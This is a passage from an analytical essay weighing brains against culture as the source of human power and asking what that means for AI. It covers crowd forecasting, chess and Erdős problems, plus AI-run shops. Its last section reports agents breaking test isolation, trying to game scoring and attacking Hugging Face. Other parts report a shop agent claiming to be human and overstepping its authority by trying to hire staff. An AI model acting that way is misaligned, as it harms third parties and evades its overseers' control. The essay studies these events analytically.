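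Laboratory experiments have also given mixed results. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they built arrowheads and fishing nets. The larger groups lost less of what the experimenters had shown them and made more improvements. In a later experiment, people made paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Martens*, say that the larger populations brought no benefit, but don't conclude that size never helps. People who saw several planes may have had too much information to pick out the best one, which Henrich's model assumes everybody can do.

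I find it plausible that large, well-connected groups keep more skills, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it. Henrich's defence didn't persuade his critics Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), whose *Reply to Henrich et al* in the same issue of the journal is subtitled "the Tasmanian effect and other red herrings".

### What the brain has to supply

MacLean (2016) separates the question of what cumulative culture has done for human thinking from the question of how humans became so cultural. The examples of the explorers and the Tasmanians help answer only the first, because everyone involved had a human brain.

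The capacity to absorb most of human culture must be partly biological, because apes raised among people have had the chance to learn it and haven't. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes took a baby chimpanzee called Viki into their home and brought her up much like a child. After years of training she could say about four words. An ape's throat is badly suited to speech, but apes taught sign language still fall far short of children. Chantek, the orangutan who did so well at following a pointing finger, learned around 150 signs, while an ordinary child of six knows thousands of words and can put them into sentences nobody has taught them. No ape has learned a full human language, let alone arithmetic or a trade, from growing up among people.

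Henrich told Patel that a startup problem kept other animals from acquiring that capacity. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal gains little by using it to learn from others if the others know almost nothing. But they will go on knowing almost nothing until some animals are good at learning.

Henrich suggests that several things helped our ancestors past this point two or three million years ago. The climate was changing at a rate that made learning from parents more useful than relying on instinct or starting afresh. Our ancestors already had hands that could use tools. Predators may also have forced them to live in groups of a few hundred, where someone was more likely to be doing something worth copying. After that, useful culture would have favoured brains that were better at learning it, and those brains would have produced more culture. If Henrich is right, brains and culture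 grew together, and it makes little sense to ask which came first.

Chollet argues that human intelligence depends on civilization and not just on the brain. As evidence, he cites feral children, who grew up without human culture. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in his reply for MIRI, Chollet says these children "become effectively animals" and can't acquire language when they return to society.

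Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to sight. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without light, but that doesn't mean light contains the instructions for seeing. Children have always grown up with light, so sight could evolve to depend on it. He thinks that if one child in ten had grown up in darkness, people would probably have evolved to develop sight without light. Children have also always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for minds that could develop alone. We therefore can't tell from our own minds whether such a mind is possible, and engineers can build things that evolution never did, such as wheels and steel frames.

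This is a good reply to the claim that no mind could do without a civilization. But it doesn't support crediting human power to the brain alone, because actual human brains need other people. The evidence about feral children is also poor, because there are few reliable cases, some of the children may have had disabilities before they were abandoned, and neglect harms children in many ways besides depriving them of culture.

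Deaf children in Nicaragua are a better-documented case. Until the late 1970s most of them lived apart, with no sign language to learn and only improvised gestures to use at home. When new schools brought them together, they created a sign language within a generation, and younger children who joined later made its grammar richer. They weren't feral, since they had other people and some ordinary culture, but nobody had given them a language. No group of apes has done anything similar, which suggests that human brains contribute a great deal to culture as well as taking from it.

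### Bees, chimpanzees and leopards

Two experiments published in March 2024 suggest that humans differ less sharply from other animals than some researchers had argued. Those researchers held that animals copy only behaviour they could have invented themselves, whereas people learn things far beyond what they could invent.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to pull out a drawer, hold it open, and put a wooden ball inside. None of them managed this in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next two months 14 others learned the skill.

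Alice Bridges and colleagues used a similar method with bumblebees. A bee had to push aside a blue tab and then a red one to reach sugar water in a box. Bees left with the box for up to 24 days never solved it. The researchers trained a few demonstrators by adding a reward for the first step, which they later removed. Five of 15 untrained bees that spent time with a demonstrator learned both steps.

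Bees and chimpanzees can therefore learn what they failed to invent, which counts against the strongest version of Vinding's claim that cumulative culture is a step from zero to one. But people invented both solutions, and no animal improved on them. Cumulative culture requires a species to invent such solutions itself and repeatedly build on them. The experiments do suggest that the ability to copy is not what makes cumulative culture rare, since a bumblebee can copy with about a million neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain.

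*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* compares chimpanzees with leopards, which helps separate the effect of brains from that of culture because neither species has much accumulated culture or technology. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter but have no control over leopards, so intelligence alone does not reliably bring dominance.

One commenter on the post thinks the threshold is being able to make better weapons than other animals are born with. The commenter argues that human-level intelligence wouldn't make up for the drawbacks of a large brain in a world where nobody could make such weapons. Others propose shelter and stored food, or large-scale cooperation. All of these suggestions imply that the value of a better mind depends on what its surroundings allow it to do, but we can't infer from them what the surroundings would allow a mind better than ours to do.

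### What each reading implies for AI

If better brains were the main cause of human power, a better learning algorithm could give AI a comparable advantage over us. But humans had brains like ours long before they became powerful. By one commenter's dates, our species appeared about 200,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so it spent about 94% of its history without farms, cities or writing. Another commenter points out that foragers had sophisticated tools and skills, but they did not control the planet. An AI could move much faster because it would start with the knowledge in our libraries, though that advantage would come from accumulated culture as well as from a better brain.

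Grace argued that if culture was the main source of human power, we should not expect one clever AI working alone to become very powerful. A population of AIs might do much better, because it would start with a huge stock of useful knowledge instead of having to build one up.

Henrich's model has a less obvious implication for such a population. When learners copy perfectly, α and β are both zero. A population of exact copies would therefore never lose a skill, even if there were only two of them. But the formula also gives zero improvement, however many copies there are, because all progress in the model comes from variation among learners. AIs that shared everything perfectly would have to improve by some other route, such as running experiments or deliberately varying the copies. (Henrich's own worry about AI collectives was that they might be too uniform.)

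The apes and the Nicaraguan children suggest that neither reading is right by itself. Suppose brains and culture each multiplied human power by ten, for a total factor of one hundred. Taking away either one would remove 90% of that power, so it would be correct to attribute 90% to brains and equally correct to attribute 90% to culture. On this assumption, it is pointless to ask what share belongs to each, but one can still ask how much a better mind would add to today's culture.

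Human history provides very little evidence about how much brains and culture each contributed to human power. All living people have similar brains, so differences in power between societies come almost entirely from culture, institutions and resources, and this would be true even if brains mattered enormously. Chimpanzees and leopards have different brains, but there is hardly any culture for the better brain to use. Only our own lineage acquired a great deal of both brainpower and culture, and its brains, language, tools and group size all changed together, so this single case fits almost any account of how much each contributed. The AI in the ape comparison would have a much better mind than ours and access to all of our culture, and nothing in the historical record has had that combination.

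## Whether many minds can match one more capable mind

Soares thought that adding people to an organization stops helping with the hardest problems, while Grace thought that one clever AI would matter little compared with a hundred thousand workers. Both could be right, because the value of extra people depends on the task.

### Averaging and searching

Suppose a crowd estimates next year's oil price and takes the average of its members' answers. Each person's error has variance σ², so a typical error is about σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and they tend to cancel out. If everyone has read the same misleading article, ρ is high and the average keeps the mistake. The variance of the average of *n* answers is

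σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the crowd's *effective number*, the number of fully independent judges whose average would be just as accurate:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For 10,000 people with ρ = 0.3, this is 10,000/3,000.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors | 10 judges count as | 100 judges count as | 10,000 judges count as |
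|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between people's errors is ρ, averaging their judgments can never be more accurate than averaging 1/ρ independent judgments, however large the crowd. With ρ = 0.3, one judge whose typical error was about 55% of everyone else's would be as accurate as the average of 10,000 people, since 1/√3.3 is about 0.55. A moderately better mind can therefore match a very large crowd when the task is to average judgments.

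Numbers help much more when people are searching for something that anyone can recognize once somebody has found it, such as the combination to a lock. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To match them, a single mind would need a 63% chance, more than 600 times that of any one member. But if each person has no chance, adding more people doesn't help, and one mind with even a slight chance would do better than all of them.

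Neither formula covers work in which each person does a different part and the group needs all the parts, as in most of the Manhattan Project.

### Copies of one AI

Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, ten copies would count as 1.1 independent judges, and so would Karnofsky's 300 million copies. An AI company that wanted better judgments would gain far more from a better model, or from a second model that makes different mistakes, than from more copies.

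Copies are more useful for searching. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can take different routes. If each run had a one in a hundred million chance of solving the problem, at least one of 300 million runs would succeed about 95% of the time. That assumes the runs are independent. Answers must also be easy to check, or a correct one would be lost among nearly 300 million wrong ones. Extra copies don't help if the solution needs an idea that the model never produces.

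### Kasparov against fifty thousand people

On 21 June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the best chess player in the world, began an internet game against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move. Expert advisers then had 12 hours to write their recommendations, and the public had another 18 to discuss them and vote. The World Team played the move with the most votes, even if it got less than half of them.

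Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten internet users who voted on their moves in 1996. Microsoft, which hosted the 1999 game, wanted to avoid a repeat, so it recruited four strong players aged 14 to 19 as advisers, set up a forum, and had a grandmaster explain the positions. Volunteers analysed possible moves with chess programs on many computers, and a group of Russian grandmasters in St Petersburg published its own recommendations. Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players. He could also read his opponents' plans on the public forum, while they couldn't see his analysis.

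On the tenth move one of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, found a queen move not played in any recorded game. It won 53% of the vote and forced Kasparov into a complicated fight. A few moves later many commentators thought the World Team was at least equal.

Krush became the centre of the team. She kept a tree of possible continuations and updated it with suggestions and refutations from the forum, so people repeated less of one another's work. Much stronger players began sending her ideas. On move 18, one of them, Alexander Khalifman, found a subtle pawn move, which Krush recommended. The other three advisers recommended a knight move, but the voters chose Khalifman's by 43% to 35%. The voters followed Krush's recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

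Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky infers from the result that beating a thousand brains working in parallel doesn't take a thousand times one brain's processing power. He concludes that humans "often just don't agglomerate very efficiently", presumably because speech carries so little information between brains.

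The first point is clearly right. Kasparov had two helpers and the World Team had 50,000 members, so the number of people was a very poor guide to the result. But most members had almost no chance of finding a better move than Krush or Khalifman, and many voters relied on the same few recommendations. Under both formulas, we would expect the team to play roughly as well as its best analysts and computers, with little benefit from the other tens of thousands.

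The main problem may have been poor coordination rather than slow communication. After the tenth move, Microsoft asked the advisers to stop coordinating with one another, and on moves 15 and 16 they recommended four different moves. On move 19, the winning choice got only 35% of the vote. A team with a captain could have used the same analysis without splitting its votes.

The World Team also did much better than Karpov's opponents had three years earlier. It had stronger players and better computers, but it also had a way to collect good ideas and persuade people to use them. This is some evidence that organization can make a group more capable. One loss is also weak evidence of how close the sides were, since two equal opponents who draw half their games each lose a quarter of them.

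### How much room there is above the best player

Vinding used chess to argue that the best humans already perform near the ceiling, citing Carlsen's record rating of 2882 against about 3600 for perfect play. He also noted that computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion, and that they had about a million times more computing power by the end.

Current chess programs suggest that his ceiling is slightly too low. The strongest are rated somewhat above 3600 on lists that hobbyists compile from games between programs, and new versions still gain points. The comparison with Carlsen is rough because these programs rarely play rated games against people, so the two rating scales may no longer match.

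Chess programs do seem to be near a ceiling, though. Organizers of top computer tournaments make the programs start from positions that favor one side, because otherwise nearly every game would be a draw. Even a perfect program probably couldn't beat today's best programs often, which supports Vinding's view of chess.

But a limit on how well chess can be played doesn't help a crowd reach that limit. The best programs kept improving for a quarter of a century after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and people cannot make up the difference by voting. If nobody in the crowd can see why a move is good, nobody can persuade the others to choose it. Because human ability varies as widely as Vinding describes, a chess team also depends much more on its best members than on its size. The World Team, for example, depended on Krush and the grandmasters who helped her.

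### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting world events resembles the work of governments and companies more than chess does. It is also one of the tasks at which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its community of users by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

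Metaculus directly compares the combined forecasts of AI bots with those of human forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots based only on the 198 questions the Pros didn't answer. It then combined each group's forecasts in the same way, taking the median for yes-or-no questions.

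For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is

100 ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average scores:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
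|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros came out ahead every time, but their lead in both 2026 tournaments was too small to be statistically significant. In the spring they did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

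Adding more bots eventually made the team worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but scores then fell as the team grew to about fifty. Metaculus attributes the decline to the weaker bots. The effective-number formula assumes all judges are equally accurate, so it cannot predict this decline. Correlated errors might explain why teams of ten did hardly better than teams of two, but the scores alone don't establish this. At least one developer tried to reduce the correlation by including Grok, xAI's model, in a bot that combined several companies' models.

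AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

An AI that wins the Cup has outscored every other entrant, but not necessarily the community prediction, which combines all participants' forecasts. The community prediction is the better test of collective intelligence because such averages usually beat most of the individual forecasters who contribute to them. Luck also matters more in a single contest with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, treats these results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. It gives more weight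 to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark.

Prediction markets also allow AI to be compared with a crowd, because their prices combine the judgments of many people with money at stake. The Hindustan Times article reports that a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it can't be typical of AI traders. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%, and acknowledges that this could be luck.

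Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore survived, but only narrowly. They argued that good forecasters are near a limit set by chance. If so, bots that catch up with the Pros should stop improving relative to them. A clear and repeated win over the Pro team would count against this argument.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is a good test of the ability to search for solutions, because software can check a proof that people had failed to find. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested AI models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularize. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 still open in August 2026. A solution to each had to be important enough that a leading journal would publish it if a person had produced it.

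Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 in computing costs and 72 hours of working time. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1 in this run, but the solution cost $405 at the model's actual prices, so it didn't count.

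Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. It solved five problems in all:

| Problem | Human work before 2026 | AI result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Open since 1931, with partial results in 1956 and 1998 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring infinite networks | Posed in a 1982 paper | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
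| 126: prime factors of sums | Partial result in 1934; Erdős later asked several times for a better one | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside networks | Open since 1962, with many special cases proved | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Many special cases proved | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Nobody has counted the mathematicians who tried each problem or the hours they spent. Bloom says most of the 68 have received a great deal of attention over the past few decades, but that could mean a dozen specialists or several hundred. An old problem may also have gone years without anyone working on it. We therefore can't infer from these results how many human researchers an AI can match.

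The proof of problem 548 is surprisingly short. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any network with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links between them contains every tree with *k* points, where *k* is no larger than *n*. A tree is a connected network with no loops.

Astra's proof considers every way of putting the *n* points in order, and counts how many times the first point has a link to a later one. If the network has *m* links, the total over all orderings is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. The proof then shows step by step that if some tree with *k* points is missing from the network, this total can be at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. So

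2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!,

which gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A network with more links than that must therefore contain the tree.

People had missed this argument for more than sixty years, even though mathematicians can follow it. One possible reason is that their attempts were not independent. Researchers in a field learn the same methods from the same papers, so a thousand of them may search in far fewer than a thousand different ways. An AI could then find something they had all overlooked without being better at mathematics than the whole field.

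Copies of Astra sometimes solved the same problem with different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

Astra made 172 more attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without solving any. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 172 would still fail about 18% of the time, so these results are consistent with either a small chance or none. The difference would matter to anyone who could afford many more attempts, because a hundred independent attempts at each problem would solve about 63% of them if the chance were 1%, and none if it were zero.

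According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. At least 12 of the 17 were problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's tests. The total doesn't show how much of this progress was due to better models and how much to more attempts.

The requirement to use Lean probably makes AI look weaker than it is. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof needed. But the models could also consult 476,000 mathematics papers, so they were using the work of the same community whose open problems they were trying to solve.

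### What institutions do besides answer questions

In all these contests, somebody else chose the question and decided what counted as success. A company or government has to do much of that itself. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. A system that could solve all 68 problems would still need someone to pose the next ones, unless it could also find the right questions.

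Institutions also have to choose between actions, so they need to know what would happen under each one. A finance minister can have a good forecast that a recession is likely and still not know whether a tax cut would prevent it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse than the best human forecasters at conditional questions.

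A rival institution can respond to an AI system's actions, unlike an open problem or most forecasting questions. The World Team could answer Kasparov only with legal chess moves, but a company that is losing to an AI system could cut off the system's access, sue its owner or ask the government to intervene. The company may also own factories or hold licences that better thinking alone can't replace.

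An AI that outperforms human forecasters may at first strengthen the institutions that can afford it. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic advises a large American company on likely regulatory changes and has worked for the British government.

Searching for weaknesses could still endanger an institution when a single one is enough to let an attacker in. Suppose an organization has 1,000 separate systems, and each has a 99.9% chance of resisting an attack. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%. Here the organization's size helps the attacker, who can also check at once whether an attempt has worked. An AI could be very good at finding such weaknesses and still be unable to run the organization it had broken into.

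## How much of human civilization AI systems can use

Someone who takes over a bakery needs four kinds of thing from society. The recipes and food-safety rules are written knowledge. A baker's feel for when dough has risen enough is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn through practice and apprenticeship and don't fully write down. The ovens, staff and regular customers are physical and organizational assets. The new owner also needs affordances, such as the ability to sign the lease, open a bank account and get a licence to sell food.

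An AI system could have plenty of one of these and almost none of another. Grace's argument that AI would face a hard contest depends partly on people withholding affordances, while Karnofsky's headquarters scenario assumes that AIs can get affordances and assets with human help.

### Written knowledge

AI systems already have a large share of humanity's written knowledge, and they can pick out what is relevant to a problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those who could use language models were right a little over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. Much of the information was presumably online for both groups, so the models probably helped mainly by finding and applying it.

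A lot of writing isn't public, though. Companies keep designs, customer records and the results of failed experiments to themselves. An AI can read these only if somebody gives it access or it breaks in.

### Know-how

Grace points out that people also inherit knowledge that nobody has put into words. They copy other people's habits, and they receive objects that embody what the makers knew. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the thinking of the people who built the factory, even if he or she couldn't explain why the machines are arranged as they are. Nobody could learn all of this from the internet.

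An AI in charge of the factory could benefit in the same way without understanding the design. Grace therefore thinks AI systems could probably use this kind of knowledge too, as long as people gave them the same options that people have. An AI would need such options to get control of a factory.

Other know-how is manual and visual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help beginners acquire it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5% of the group with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without them, and the difference was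 not statistically significant.

Only nine people in total succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. A pooled analysis of all the tasks suggested a modest benefit but was also consistent with no benefit.

The result is only indirect evidence about what AI systems can do, because it measures what beginners learned from a model's answers. Beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognize a bad answer. An AI directing trained technicians would not have this problem, and one operating laboratory robots would have different problems.

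The evidence is also dated. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived more than halfway through the trial. Models have since improved a great deal on METR's software tasks. That doesn't show that they are any better at teaching manual skills, but the 2025 result may no longer hold.

An AI may not need tacit knowledge if it can pay people who have it. Bob, the average American in Grace's thought experiment, has furniture without knowing carpentry. Several companies have tried putting an AI in Bob's position, or even his employer's.

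### AI shopkeepers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first of these trials, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, provided the equipment. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. At one point the AI also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

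Newer models and better tools made a large difference. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by the end of the year, and that the business had expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring the AI shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, which gives employees a kind of institutional memory that helps them avoid common mistakes. The AI did better after people gave it the kind of procedure that human businesses have long used.

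Adding an AI manager helped much less. Anthropic wanted it to impose discipline, but the manager approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to agree. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Descriptions of the law are easy to find online and were probably in the model's training data, so the model may well have had the knowledge without applying it.

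Anthropic also limited what the shopkeeper could do. It could not make payments, so it had to check with a person before buying anything, and people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

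Andon Labs gave its next agents much more freedom. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that sells books, candles and games. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made nearly all the design and stock decisions and hired two people. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The founders say they want to learn where such systems fail, not to build a chain of shops.

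Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet service, opened accounts with wholesalers, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. These agents could therefore use many of the resources available to a human shopkeeper.

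Neither business had made a profit. In its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Market had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. If that figure includes rent, which was $7,500 a month, then rent accounts for $30,000, or about half of the loss. New shops often lose money, however, and Andon Labs didn't fund a similar shop run by a human for comparison.

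Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, saying that earlier orders had dropped out of it.

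Luna, an AI store manager, approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. An AI can have read more about retail management than any person and still fail to keep track of what is happening in one shop.

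The staff made up for some of this. One of Luna's employees told the New York Times, in an interview that Entrepreneur quotes, that she had to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgot things. She didn't think an AI boss could manage without people. The agents got some use out of their workers' practical knowledge, but the workers also had to notice what the agents missed and speak up.

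Owning assets also means protecting them from people who want to take them. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to manipulate its vending agent, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they got it to give away its entire stock. An AI that customers can manipulate like this would also have trouble keeping a headquarters. This weakness may not last, since the agent had already become much better at ordinary business within a few months.

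### Who owns the shop

Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop, helped with permits, and formally employs and pays the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's lead agent for the café advertised for a barista, read the applications, held phone interviews and made an offer on its own. But choosing a worker doesn't make an agent that worker's legal employer.

Legal systems generally treat an AI system as property or a tool. It can't own money or be a party to a contract in its own name, but a person or company can make contracts through it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can form a contract that binds whoever was using them, even if no person reviewed what they did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information its chatbot gave a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the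 chatbot was a separate legal entity. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person.

AI agents can therefore do a lot of business without owning any of it. Any profit from Andon Market would belong to Andon Labs. Grace argues that when earnings go to the owners of AI systems, the systems are at a severe disadvantage compared with people, and there is less reason to expect them to gain power gradually. Unlike a human manager, Luna has no salary it could save to start a rival shop.

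But people often control assets they don't own. The managers of a large company decide how to spend billions of dollars that belong to its shareholders. If an AI ran a business well, the owners might let it reinvest the profits, and it could come to control more and more resources without legally owning any of them. The owners could take the business back, but only if they noticed that something was wrong and still had people who could run it. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, gives reasons why competition might push owners to hand over this kind of control.

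Grace suggests that owners might hold back because an employer can't easily check an AI system's goals or how it will behave in an unusual case. A slightly less capable person may therefore be the better choice for a job that requires trust. She expects this to slow the use of AI where its advantage is small. It would not necessarily stop owners from using AI where the advantage was large.

### A library or a rival?

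Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, which puts them in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. If they are right, asking what an AI can own or control wrongly assumes that it is the kind of thing that could compete with people.

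The price of coffee combines part of what thousands of people may know about this year's harvest into a single number. A café owner can use that number without understanding coffee farming. The price leaves out most of the detail, but it helps strangers coordinate. A language model likewise condenses an enormous amount of human writing into a form that people can use. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly getting help from thousands of earlier applicants and from the people who rated the model's answers during training.

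People can also observe a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and think of new goals. Farrell and colleagues say large models lack these abilities and won't get them from more data and computing power. They accept that some artificial system might have them one day, since human brains do. In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi again rejected the idea that large models are becoming agents with motives of their own, calling it a "category error".

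If Farrell and colleagues are right, asking whether language models will outcompete humanity is like asking whether printing will. Printing helped bring about the French Revolution, but as a tool that people used rather than a contender for power. They think large models might also have profound effects, and worry that the companies that own the models will benefit at other people's expense. The contest would then be among people, some with better tools than others.

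This view explains very well where a model's knowledge comes from, but not what a larger system can do with that knowledge. Unlike a price, a system built around a language model can act in the world, even if the model was trained to predict text. A developer can connect the model to a browser and a credit card, and feed the result of each action back to it. Farrell and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, before most of the evidence about such systems appeared.

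### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks and intended each agent to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

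The agents built on one another's work, and those that started later could read what earlier ones had posted. About ten hours after the first message, the agent that had set up the message board gave a newcomer a file of its research so far. The newcomer then began to coordinate hundreds of others, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. METR concludes that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone.

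Unlike a library, the agents acted on the world, learned from the results and organized themselves in a way nobody had asked for. They also took an affordance that OpenAI had not given them, so people's power to withhold affordances depends on their security. However, the test gave the agents their aim, a passing score, and they found a forbidden way to pursue it. The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can act as agents, but weaker evidence that they originate goals. In a conflict, the source of a goal may not matter much, since an assigned goal can do as much damage as one the AI came up with itself.

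The agents also passed on a mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers that the test would accept, but they believed a second check would catch them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which METR understands OpenAI had never implemented.

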